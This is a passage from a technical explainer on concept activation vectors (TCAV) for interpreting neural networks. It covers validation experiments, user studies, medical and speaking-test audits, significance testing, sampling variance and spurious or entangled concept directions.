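They also added small, calculated changes to random noise and to pictures of other things, so that the network wrongly classified both sets of images as zebras with near-total confidence. The TCAV scores of these images were distributed differently from those of real zebras. An unusual pattern of scores might therefore help to flag manipulated inputs, but the researchers consider the experiment too simple to support a defence.

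### A test with captions

A stronger test needs a network whose reliance on a concept is known by other means. Kim and colleagues built a dataset of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with a caption written on each image. In one version, the caption always named the right class. In others, random words replaced some of the captions, so that at a noise level of 30% about three in ten were wrong. They trained four networks at different noise levels. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

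To estimate whether the network had learned to use the pictures or the captions, they removed the captions and measured accuracy, which should stay high only if the network had relied on the pictures. They then fitted image CAVs to pictures of each class, and caption CAVs to captions surrounded by scrambled pixels, and compared the TCAV scores with the accuracies.

The two measures agreed. For cabs, accuracy without captions was high at every noise level, and so was the score for the image concept. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. This is the best evidence in the original paper that TCAV scores track what a network has learned, because the check doesn't depend on anyone's intuition.

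The published comparison is small, covering two classes and four networks, and the researchers judged the match by eye. Accuracy without captions is also an approximate measure of how much a network relies on them. A network may use the caption whenever there is one and still recognise a cab without it. Another might do badly without captions partly because it was never trained on images that lacked them. To measure reliance when both picture and caption are present, researchers could keep the picture, replace its correct caption with a wrong one, and count how often the prediction follows the caption.

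### Tests with people

Kim and colleagues used the same networks to test what people learn from saliency maps. They recruited 50 workers online and chose two networks, one trained with perfectly reliable captions and one with entirely random captions. Each worker completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two types of saliency map. In each task, they saw four images with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network on ten-point scales, and rated their confidence.

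The maps correctly conveyed which concept was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference or chose the wrong concept. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

The study shows that these two kinds of saliency map misled the workers in this setting. None of the workers saw a TCAV score, so the study doesn't show that TCAV would have helped them more. The paper compares their reading of the maps with the researchers' own reading of TCAV scores.

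In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Kim, asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers were sound, and others relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had planted in the training images. Participants saw TCAV scores, SmoothGrad saliency maps, a ranking of influential training images, or only the predictions. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible irrelevant signals.

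Without the warning, the median rating of the flawed classifier was 3 with every kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. With the warning, it fell to 2 among TCAV users and stayed at 3 for the other two methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants rejected the flawed classifier only when they used TCAV and knew what might be wrong. The warning's effect makes sense, since an analyst has to name a concept before testing it. TCAV's advantage over saliency maps is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Among participants with the warning, the median rating of the sound classifier was 3 with TCAV and 4 with SmoothGrad, so the gap between the sound and the flawed classifier was one point with either method. TCAV users may have been more sceptical of both classifiers.

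### Grading eye disease

The original paper's medical example is diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The network grades photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade these photographs by looking for specific signs, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels or scars from laser treatment, and Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts.

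For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for one that is irrelevant at that level. The level 1 scores partly disagreed with medical practice, because one kind of aneurysm scored relatively high although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. The network also often graded level 1 images as level 2, which is consistent with giving this sign the wrong weight. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on this kind of aneurysm for level 1.

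The researchers used TCAV here to suggest a possible cause for a known error. They consulted only one expert, and they did not test the suggestion by changing how the network responds to the aneurysms and checking whether the errors became rarer.

### Bias in automated speaking tests

In classification, TCAV counts inputs that belong to a class. A system that marks a speaking test outputs a score rather than a class, so Labroo and colleagues use a regression version that Wei, Gales and Knill had developed for an earlier type of grader. The concepts in their study are still yes-or-no labels, such as whether the candidate's first language is Dutch. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2018) extends the method differently, by fitting directions to concepts that are themselves quantities, such as how irregular the cell nuclei are in breast tissue.

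The measure is one minus the cosine of the angle between the CAV and the gradient of the predicted score, calculated for each speaker and then averaged over speakers. A value of 1 means that the two are perpendicular and the score is insensitive to the concept. Values below 1 mean that moving along the CAV tends to raise the score, and values above 1 mean that it tends to lower it. In the first zebra example, the gradient (3, −1) has length 3.16 and its dot product with the CAV is 1, so the cosine is 1 / 3.16 = 0.32 and the measure is 0.68. Dividing by the gradient's length makes different layers easier to compare, but it removes the units, so the result doesn't show how many marks a concept is worth.

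Labroo and colleagues analysed two graders using answers from 1,657 candidates in a business English test. Human examiners had marked the answers from 0 to 6. One grader, built on the language model BERT, receives only a transcript. The other, built on the speech recognition model Whisper, also receives the audio. The researchers examined two layers of each. The table shows their results and, for each attribute, the average human mark of candidates who have it minus the average of those who don't. "A2" is the second-lowest of six levels on the European scale of language ability.

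| Concept | Gap in human marks | BERT, 600 numbers | BERT, 20 numbers | Whisper, 2,048 numbers | Whisper, 64 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least level A2 | +2.51 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| First language Dutch | +0.82 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| First language Gujarati | −0.45 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Female | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

Gender in the Whisper grader is the clearest case of a concept that a layer encodes with little apparent effect on the output. A linear classifier identified speakers' gender from the layer with 2,048 numbers with 85.0% accuracy, but the sensitivity measure was 1.02. Overfitting may explain part of that accuracy, because the researchers measured it on the training set and the layer has more numbers than there were speakers. The measure for the same layer was also 1.02 in a second collection of recordings, where the researchers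 had to infer gender from the voice.

The researchers conclude that the BERT grader becomes more sensitive with depth, because the value for Dutch falls from 0.91 to 0.52. Some of this change may be due to the size of the layers. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.04 for the 600-dimensional layer and 0.22 for the 20-dimensional one. In both layers, the value for Dutch is therefore about twice as far from 1 as a random direction's value would typically be. The value of 1.11 for "female" in the smaller layer, which the researchers describe as a very slight sensitivity, is closer to 1 than a random direction's value would typically be. This is only a rough yardstick, because real activations don't fill their space evenly, but it is a reason to compare each value with those of random directions in the same layer.

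The result also depended on how the direction was fitted. Labroo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. They fitted CAVs to these lists and then mapped the CAVs back to the original layer. The concepts became easier to separate, but the value for Dutch in BERT's smaller layer moved from 0.52 to 0.92. The grader and the candidates were the same, so an audit could report a strong or weak effect depending on how it fitted the direction.

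Even the value of 0.52 isn't evidence of unfairness by itself. Human examiners gave Dutch speakers an average mark of 4.46, against 3.64 for everyone else, so a direction that separates Dutch speakers from other candidates may partly represent better English. Fitting the CAV to Dutch and other speakers with the same human marks would remove much of that difference, and any remaining sensitivity would be stronger evidence of bias.

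## Sampling noise and what the significance test shows

Even a random set of images yields a CAV, and its TCAV score may be high by chance. Kim and colleagues added a significance test to guard against this and published only scores that passed it.

### Refitting and testing against 0.5

The analyst keeps the concept set, draws a fresh set of random comparison images, fits a new CAV and computes a new TCAV score. Kim and colleagues typically repeat this 500 times. They expect the scores for a meaningful concept to be consistent, and they use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean differs from 0.5:

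t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of refits)

The further t is from zero, the less likely it is that chance differences between refits produced the result. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They set this number at two, so a 5% threshold becomes 2.5%. *Detecting Concepts*, a guide to the method, instead counts every concept the analyst tests. If layers are counted too, testing 20 concepts in 10 layers makes 200 tests, of which about 10 would pass an uncorrected 5% threshold by chance.

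Significance also depends on the number of refits. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10 refits, t is 0.02 / 0.032, or about 0.6, which is far from significant. Around 130 refits are enough to pass the 2.5% threshold. With 500 refits, t is 0.02 / 0.0045, or about 4.5, and such a result would occur by chance about once in 100,000 times. Since more refits require only more computing time, an analyst can make almost any mean score other than exactly 0.5 significant. A significant mean score of 0.52 still means that the concept sensitivity is positive for only 52% of the class on average.

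### Comparing with random CAVs

A common variant replaces the fixed value of 0.5 with a control group. The analyst fits more CAVs that each separate one random set from another, then tests whether the concept's mean score differs from theirs. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) uses this version for concepts that an algorithm finds in image patches. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) fits 30 CAVs per concept and uses Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, with a significance threshold of 1%.

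They find that the random CAVs' mean score is often very close to 0.5. This is because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV, turning a score of 0.7 into 0.3, and both labellings are equally likely. The variant therefore often gives a similar answer to the original test and depends on the number of refits in the same way. If the control group has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the concept with a mean of 0.52 gives a t of 0.8 with 30 CAVs in each group and 3.2 with 500.

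The spread of the random scores can be more informative than their mean. Nicolson and colleagues point out that if only linear steps follow a layer, the gradient is the same for every input, so each CAV scores exactly 0 or 1. About half of random CAVs in such a layer would score 1 and the rest 0. The researchers exclude these layers, including the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, from their analysis.

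Another problem is that the concept set stays the same in every refit. Suppose it consists of 30 random photographs that happen to be slightly bluer than average. Each refit compares them with new images, so every CAV points partly towards blue. Over 500 refits, the scores might have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a t of 22. But if the mean scores of other random concept sets vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean of 0.6 is unremarkable. A fairer control would put many random concept sets through the whole procedure and compare their mean scores with the real concept's.

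Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, also conclude that the t-test underestimates how much scores vary by chance. They propose a permutation test that, 500 times, shuffles the concept labels among the images, fits a CAV to the shuffled labels and computes its score. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as far from 0.5 as the real score. Using more shuffles makes the p-value more precise but does not push it towards zero.

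The researchers compared the tests in five layers of GoogleNet, using concepts and classes that seemed unrelated (colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark"). The t-test found a significant effect in every case. For sharks, the permutation test reduced the share of significant results from 100% to 60%. The share fell to 13% when they also replaced the gradient with the change in probability after a larger step along the CAV, and to 0% when they then corrected for multiple tests.

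Nobody knows whether GoogleNet ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so these percentages are not exact error rates. But a test does little to separate meaningful concepts from meaningless ones if every unlikely pair passes it. The 60% also suggests that a better test solves only part of the problem.

### What a repeatable score establishes

A concept that passes the t-test has a mean score different from 0.5 for one network, one layer and one concept set. The test doesn't check whether the CAVs represent the named concept. If all 500 CAVs respond partly to grass rather than stripes, the result can still be highly significant, because the error is the same each time. A badly chosen comparison set can cause an equally repeatable error.

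The result may also fail to carry over to another network. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* examined networks that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiograms. The researchers trained the same architecture five times from different random starting points and tested nine combinations of concept and network depth. Three gave consistent results across the five networks, two were inconclusive and four showed signs of changing direction. An effect could pass a check for confounding in one network and reverse in another. This matters little to someone auditing a single network, but it rules out general conclusions about how such networks detect the condition.

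### Why more comparison images may not steady the score

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much CAVs and TCAV scores change when the analyst draws new comparison images. They define a CAV's variance as the sum of the variances of its entries. For the difference of means, this equals the variance of a single image divided by N, because the concept set's average is fixed and the comparison set's average is a mean of N independent images. They prove that logistic regression and the SVM follow the same 1/N rule when N is large, so ten times as many comparison images should cut the variance to a tenth.

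The sensitivity of an input follows this rule too, because it is the dot product of the CAV with a fixed gradient. The TCAV score may not follow it, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose sampling noise gives an input's sensitivity a standard deviation of 0.2 with 25 comparison images, 0.1 with 100 and 0.02 with 2,500. The table shows how often a new CAV would give the input a negative sensitivity.

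| Sensitivity without noise | N = 25 | N = 100 | N = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 16% | under 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 48% | 46% | 31% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Wenkmann and Garreau call inputs with sensitivities at or near zero borderline points. All the inputs share one CAV, so a small change in it can flip the signs of many borderline sensitivities together, and adding more zebra photographs doesn't average the effect away. The variance stays high however many images are used only if sensitivities are exactly zero; if they are close to zero, it eventually falls, but this takes far more images than analysts normally use.

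The researchers tested this on four kinds of data:

- For images, they tested stripes, zigzags and dots in ResNet50 and other classifiers.
- For tables, they tested "male" and "female" in a small network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000.
- For text, they tested positive, negative and neutral adjectives in a BERT classifier of film reviews and in a small language model, SmolLM2.
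- For images combined with text, they used the models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. With CLIP, the output was the similarity between a zebra photograph and the words "a photo of a zebra".

They increased N from 10 to 300, fitted 50 CAVs at each value and repeated the experiment ten times. They report that CAV variance fell roughly as 1/N throughout, while the variance of the TCAV score stayed about constant in most settings.

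The curves they fitted to the results differ greatly between estimators. Each curve has the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that remains however large N becomes. The table gives the curves for one intermediate layer of ResNet50.

| Estimator | CAV variance, N = 10 | CAV variance, N = 300 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, N = 10 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
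| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

If the CAV variance had declined as 1/N, it would have fallen by a factor of 30. It fell by a factor of about 21 for the difference of means, 7 for logistic regression and only 1.6 for the SVM, the default in the original software. The SVM's CAVs therefore remained unstable in this layer, so borderline points can't fully explain why its scores did too. One possible cause of the unstable CAVs is the fitting procedure, which processes the images in random order and can give different CAVs for the same images.

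### Dividing the images between runs

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many comparison images as possible when an analyst needs a stable direction, for instance to remove a shortcut from a network. For a stable TCAV score, they suggest dividing the images between several runs of modest size and averaging the scores. When they divided 2,000 images between more and more runs, the variance of the average fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of runs.

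The fitted curves show when this helps. With R images in a single run, the variance is a/R + b. With s runs of R/s images each, every run has a variance of as/R + b, and averaging independent runs divides this by s:

variance of the average = a/R + b/s

Dividing the images among several runs therefore reduces only b. For logistic regression in the ResNet50 layer, the standard deviation is 0.038 with one run of 300 images and 0.016 with ten runs of 30. In one BERT layer, the fitted b for the difference of means is almost zero, and the standard deviation is 0.039 either way. For logistic regression in the same layer, the standard deviation is 0.15 with a single run of 300, and dividing the images would reduce it considerably.

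A stable average can still be misleading. For the input whose sensitivity without noise is 0.1, a CAV fitted with 100 comparison images gives a positive sign 84% of the time. A CAV fitted with 10 images has about three times as much noise and gives a positive sign only 62% of the time. Averaging ten small runs therefore gives an expected score of 0.62 for this input, although the score without noise is 1. Schnoor and colleagues object to dividing the images because it shifts scores towards 0.5 in this way.

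### One CAV with a smoothed score

Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses every available image to fit one CAV. It replaces the count of positive signs with the smooth curve Φ introduced earlier, and it adjusts the curve's steepness for each input:

score = average over the class of Φ(κSᵢ / τᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the sensitivity of input i, and τᵢ is the standard deviation that sampling noise gives it. The steepness α for the input is κ/τᵢ. With the difference of means, the analyst can estimate τᵢ without any refits. If gᵢ is the input's gradient, and the two sets contain n_c and n_r images, then

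τᵢ² = (variance of gᵢ · h over the concept set) / n_c + (variance of gᵢ · h over the comparison set) / n_r

Schnoor and colleagues derive two choices of κ, assuming that the noise follows a normal distribution:

- With κ = 1, each term is the probability that the input's sensitivity without noise is positive, if the analyst had no prior expectation about its value.
- With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as an average over s runs, and its variance is no larger.

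An input with a measured sensitivity of 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1 contributes Φ(1) = 0.84 under the first choice. Under the second, with s = 5, κ is 0.5 and the input contributes Φ(0.5) = 0.69. An ordinary TCAV score counts this input as 1.

The gain from smoothing is easiest to calculate for an input whose sensitivity without noise is zero. Its contribution has a variance of 0.25 with an ordinary sign count and 0.083 with κ = 1. Averaging five runs gives 0.05, and the matching choice of κ gives 0.032. In general, the matching choice has two thirds of the variance of an average over two runs, and this ratio falls towards 2/π, or about 0.64, as the number of runs grows. Adding images doesn't reduce any of these four variances, because both choices of κ make the curve steeper as the noise falls.

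The researchers tested the method on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and three trained networks. They used 40, 160 or 400 images to fit each CAV, redrew the images 250 times and compared α-TCAV with an average over five runs. The matching choice had the lowest variance and closely followed the average, as the theory predicts. The ordinary score had the highest variance. Both versions of α-TCAV ranked concepts almost exactly like the methods they were meant to replace, so switching to α-TCAV would rarely change an analyst's conclusion about which concepts matter most.

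They judged accuracy against two reference directions. One came from pooling all the images with and without an attribute, so it partly reflected which species have the attribute. The other averaged comparisons made within each species. Scores with κ = 1 agreed best with the pooled reference, while the flatter κ = 0.5 was generally more reliable against the within-species one. For some smoothed scores, adding images slightly increased the error against the within-species reference, because the CAV converged more closely on a direction that mixed attribute and species.

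### Where the two papers disagree

Both papers trace the instability to counting signs, and both find that the CAV itself becomes more stable with more images. They disagree about how to use a fixed number of images. Wenkmann and Garreau compared several runs with a single run that also counts signs, but did not test a smoothed score. Schnoor and colleagues included a smoothed score in the comparison, but only with the difference of means. In their bird experiment, adding images reduced the variance of every score, including the ordinary one. This fits the small values of b that Wenkmann and Garreau found for the same estimator, but it does not show how α-TCAV would perform with an SVM, where b is larger and τᵢ is harder to estimate.

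The papers also judge scores by different standards. Wenkmann and Garreau want a score that changes little when someone repeats the analysis, but such a score can still be too close to 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues also measure how far the score is from its value without noise.

An experiment with known concept directions could settle whether averaging or the smoothed score is the better choice in practice. The photographs that Pahde and colleagues edited to add a timestamp would suit this, because the true direction, and therefore the true sensitivity, is known. Researchers could give each method the same number of images, repeat the analysis with all three estimators and measure how far each score falls from the true share of positive sensitivities. Averaging would be the better choice if its errors were smaller even where the estimate of τᵢ is poor. If the smoothed score matched or beat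 averaging with every estimator, there would be little reason to divide the images.

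## When a concept direction represents something else

Wenkmann and Garreau showed that using more comparison images makes a CAV vary less between refits, but this doesn't correct an error that recurs in every refit. For example, if grass appears in all the striped images, the CAV may respond to grass each time. A CAV that separates its example sets by something other than the concept it is named after is called a spurious concept direction. The cause can be concepts that occur together, the choice of comparison images, dataset or layer, the concept's position in the images, or deliberate tampering.

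### Red triangles

A CAV for one concept is entangled with another concept if it also responds to that other concept. To study this, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a collection of computer-generated images with four objects each. In its simple form, an object is red, green or blue; a square, circle, triangle or plus sign; and striped, spotted or solid. The researchers trained small convolutional networks to detect combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles", using three sets of images:

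- In the unrestricted set, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- In the restricted set, only triangles can be red, though triangles can also be green or blue.
- In the paired set, all red objects are triangles and all triangles are red.

They then compared the CAVs for different concepts by cosine similarity. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the unrestricted set and a small one in the restricted set. In the paired set, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

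Entanglement also affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't involve colour. Only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers with the unrestricted set, but "red" did too with the restricted set. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues infer that it probably doesn't use red, and that the high score for red is therefore misleading.

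### What error-free classification shows

The network makes no errors, so it can't require red to recognise the class. If it did, it would miss striped triangles that are blue or green. But red could still add to the logit. In the restricted set, every red object is a triangle, so a network can use red as evidence of a triangle without making mistakes.

Suppose each image contains one object, and the logit for "striped triangle" is

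z = 3 × striped + 2 × triangle + 1.5 × red − 4

where each property is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The network answers yes if z is positive.

| Object | Occurs in the restricted set? | Logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped red triangle | Yes | 2.5 | Yes |
| Striped blue triangle | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Solid red triangle | Yes | −0.5 | No |
| Striped blue circle | Yes | −1 | No |
| Solid blue circle | Yes | −4 | No |
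| Striped red circle | No | 0.5 | Yes (wrong) |

This network classifies every object in the restricted set correctly, although red adds 1.5 to the logit. It misclassifies only striped red objects that aren't triangles, and the test images contain none of these.

A high TCAV score doesn't show that the network uses red either. For the concept "red", the researchers generated images in which all four objects are red, using only combinations that the set allows. In the restricted set, every object in these images is a triangle. If the allowed combinations are equally common, one in nine objects in the random comparison images is red and one in three is a triangle. The difference of means then contains 8/9 of the displacement for red and 2/3 of the displacement for triangles, provided that the layer represents colour and shape as separate displacements that add up. In the example, red contributes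 8/9 × 1.5 = 1.33 to the sensitivity and triangles contribute 2/3 × 2 = 1.33. A network that ignored red would still have a sensitivity of 1.33 along the "red" CAV, so its score would also be high.

A direct test is to recolour a striped triangle from blue to red, leave everything else unchanged and measure the change in the logit. Both images could occur in the restricted set, so the test doesn't depend on how the network handles unfamiliar inputs. Recolouring the triangle from blue to green would show how much the logit changes with any change of colour. If red raises the logit no more than green does, the researchers' inference is correct.

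### Separating concepts that occur together

The simplest remedy is to choose examples that differ only in the concept. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) takes this approach to confounders, irrelevant features that a network may use as shortcuts, and notes that all the images used to fit a confounder's CAV usually have to come from the same class. In the restricted set, an analyst could compare red triangles with blue and green ones. The triangle component would then cancel out, and the sensitivity in the example would be 1.5 if the network used red and 0 if it didn't. The paired set doesn't allow this comparison, because it contains no red objects of other shapes and no triangles of other colours.

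A CAV's classifier can be accurate even when the CAV is entangled with another attribute. Klein (2026) gives a minimal example in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be 1 if the target concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if an unrelated attribute (the nuisance) is present and 0 otherwise. If α is between 0 and 1, the score T + αN is at least 1 for every example with the concept and at most α for every example without it. The score therefore separates the two groups perfectly, but it still changes when only N changes.

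Klein measured this effect in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one experiment, probes learned to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service. In their training data, opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on edited reviews in which only the opinion of the food changed. In Qwen, the scores of equally accurate probes shifted by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service. For probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses, changing the person's gender shifted the score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the professions.

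The cause was mainly the probes' training data. First-person writing is naturally almost unrelated to whether a product review is negative, but probes relied on it when Klein selected training reviews in which the two were correlated. Without such a correlation in the training data, the systematic effect mostly disappeared, although some sensitivity to food remained in the restaurant reviews. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that probes identified concepts about equally well when the correlation between pairs of concepts was at most 0.5, and less well when it was higher. The two results are compatible, because 90% agreement between two balanced labels is a correlation of 0.8, which is above 0.5.

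Analysts can also remove the nuisance from the activations before fitting. Klein estimated the direction in which the nuisance moved activations within each target class and projected it out. For the surgeon and nurse probes in Qwen, this reduced the effect of gender from 22% to 7% of the gap, and accuracy was equivalent. But the method requires labels for the nuisance, so it can't remove an attribute that nobody has labelled.

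*ICON decomposition* proposes considering all the labelled concepts together, by calculating how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains, given the other concepts and the class, and how much remains unexplained. In one test, the researchers added a microscope ring to skin photographs and audited a classifier that had never seen one in training. They varied the correlation between the ring and melanoma in the auditing images from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the ring, and the CAV methods also gave it substantial importance. ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers.

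The researchers treat zero as the right answer because the classifier couldn't have learned the ring as a sign of melanoma. But it might still respond to a ring that resembles something it had learned. Adding the ring to otherwise unchanged photographs and measuring the logit would check this more directly. ICON also assigns variation that concepts share to the strongest contributor. This reduces false alarms, but if two concepts always occur together, it can't show which one the network uses.

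### Forcing directions apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, instead adjust the CAVs after fitting them. They minimise

fitting error + α × sum of squared cosine similarities between different CAVs

A larger α pushes the CAVs closer to perpendicular. The researchers used photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, such as "necktie" and "moustache". They added the ordinary and adjusted versions of the "necktie" CAV separately to an image generator's internal representation. The ordinary CAV added a necktie but also a moustache and glasses, while the adjusted one added the necktie with much less effect on other attributes.

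In another experiment, they printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blonde people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn it as a shortcut. White boxes often appeared alongside the timestamps. Suppressing the ordinary timestamp direction considerably reduced accuracy on clean photographs, because it also removed useful information. Suppressing the adjusted direction preserved good accuracy on both clean and timestamped photographs.

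When α was too large, the CAVs became perpendicular but separated their concepts poorly. Correct concept directions also need not be perpendicular. In the earlier two-dimensional example, stripes moved the activation by (1, 0) and brightness moved it by (1, 1), so the correct directions had a cosine similarity of 0.71. Making them perpendicular would have made at least one wrong. The method is therefore more convincing when an independent test, such as editing images, shows that the adjusted direction is closer to the concept's real effect.

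### What the comparison set adds

The comparison images contribute as much to the difference of means as the concept images do. In Elements, CAVs for different colours often had negative cosine similarities. Nicolson and colleagues think this is because the network has learned that a red object can't also be blue or green. But the comparison set can produce the same result by itself.

Suppose a layer represents red, green and blue as three perpendicular directions of length one. Red images then average (1, 0, 0), and random images with equal amounts of each colour average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting the random average from the red average gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the same calculation for green gives (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). These two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.5, although the network represents the colours independently. With six colours the similarity would be −0.2, and the researchers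 found weaker negative similarities in a version of Elements with six colours.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the choice of comparison distribution is rather arbitrary, so a CAV can depend strongly on a decision that has little to do with the concept.

The choice of comparison images can change the sign of a concept's sensitivity. Suppose the concept images have an average activation of (3, 2), and the logit's gradient for a photograph is (3, −1). If the comparison images average (2, 2), the difference of means is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 3. If they average (3, 1), the difference is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is −1. If the vectors are not rescaled, switching from the first comparison set to the second lowers the sensitivity by 4 for any concept tested on this photograph. Fitting the CAV with several kinds of comparison images and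 checking whether the sign changes would reveal this problem.

### Clinical concepts in melanoma

Nicolson and colleagues found that the comparison set mattered in a medical example. They trained a ResNet50 to detect melanoma and tested clinical concepts that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular streaks. They also labelled three possible confounders: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. For each concept, they used 70 images and fitted 30 CAVs.

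| Type of concept | Comparison images | CAV accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Random | 50–65% |
| Clinical | Labelled "absent" for that feature | 60–75% |
| Confounders | Random | 80–90% |

The TCAV scores still looked plausible. Irregular or atypical features scored high for melanoma, as doctors would expect, and many scores agreed across layers whichever comparison set the researchers used. Someone who checked only for agreement and medical plausibility would have had little reason to doubt the scores, even though some of the classifiers were barely better than guessing.

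With "absent" comparison images, CAVs for opposite concepts often had their highest cosine similarity with each other. For example, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for "irregular vascular structures" and zero or negative similarities with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random comparison images. The researchers suspect that the shared comparison set caused it, and they conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs gives meaningful TCAV scores.

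One likely explanation is that both CAVs partly represent the presence of streaks. Let p be the displacement caused by any streaks, and let q be the displacement caused by regularity. Relative to images without streaks, images with regular streaks are displaced by p + q and images with irregular streaks by p − q. If p and q are perpendicular, the two CAVs have a positive cosine similarity whenever p is longer than q. Both can then get a high melanoma score because the network responds to streaks, whatever their regularity. A relative CAV that compares regular streaks with irregular ones would remove p and leave 2q, which represents regularity, the distinction that matters to doctors.

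### The same concept in another dataset

Changing the source of all the example images can alter the direction even more. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied one ResNet18 that classifies scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They fitted CAVs for 32 concepts, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from Pascal.

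The CAVs worked well as detectors. On average, a random image with the concept scored higher than one without it 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was below 0.1. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' contents explain the difference. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. Noise in fitting may also contribute, since two classifiers can separate the same images well in different directions. Fitting CAVs to two random halves of ADE20k would give a baseline. If those two CAVs were much more similar to each other than the ADE20k and Pascal CAVs are, the dataset would be the main cause. Comparing TCAV scores would also show whether the change in direction alters conclusions about the network.

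The researchers recommend example images that resemble the network's training data. This keeps the activations within their usual range, but it can also preserve the correlations that cause entanglement. For example, representative pictures of huskies may still contain snow. An analyst can address both problems by drawing images from the training distribution and balancing them, with equal numbers of huskies and other dogs in snow, and equal numbers elsewhere.

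### Layers that give opposite answers

TCAV can give opposite results for the same concept in different layers. Nicolson and colleagues define consistency through the function f that converts the activations of an earlier layer into those of a later one. A CAV v₁ in the earlier layer is consistent with v₂ in the later layer if, for every input,

f(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂

Adding v₁ early then has exactly the same effect as adding v₂ later. The researchers prove that this requires f to be linear apart from a part that repeats with period v₁, which is unlikely in a real network. For example, a common operation called ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 has no effect, so no single v₂ matches both cases.

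The definition is so strict that failing it is only weak evidence against a CAV's usefulness. Contradictory TCAV scores matter more in practice. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. CAV accuracy for shapes was above 93% in each layer tested, so low accuracy doesn't explain the contradiction. In an ImageNet classifier, the scores suggested that "striped" supported "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, but that neither class was sensitive to it in earlier layers.

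To measure how common this is, the researchers calculated

consistency score = |2 × (share of layers with a TCAV score above the random CAVs' mean − 0.5)|

The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction and 0 if they are evenly split. With eight layers, a six-to-two split gives 0.5. The mean was 0.841 for Elements, where 23% of scores were 0.5 or lower, and 0.868 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, where 14% were. If each of eight layers had a random direction, the mean would be about 0.27, so agreement was far better than chance. An analyst who tests only one layer could still easily miss a disagreement.

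The network itself can't be the source of the contradiction, as the chain rule of calculus shows. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the later layer's activations respond to the earlier layer's. Then

sensitivity along v₁ in the earlier layer = sensitivity along Jv₁ in the later layer

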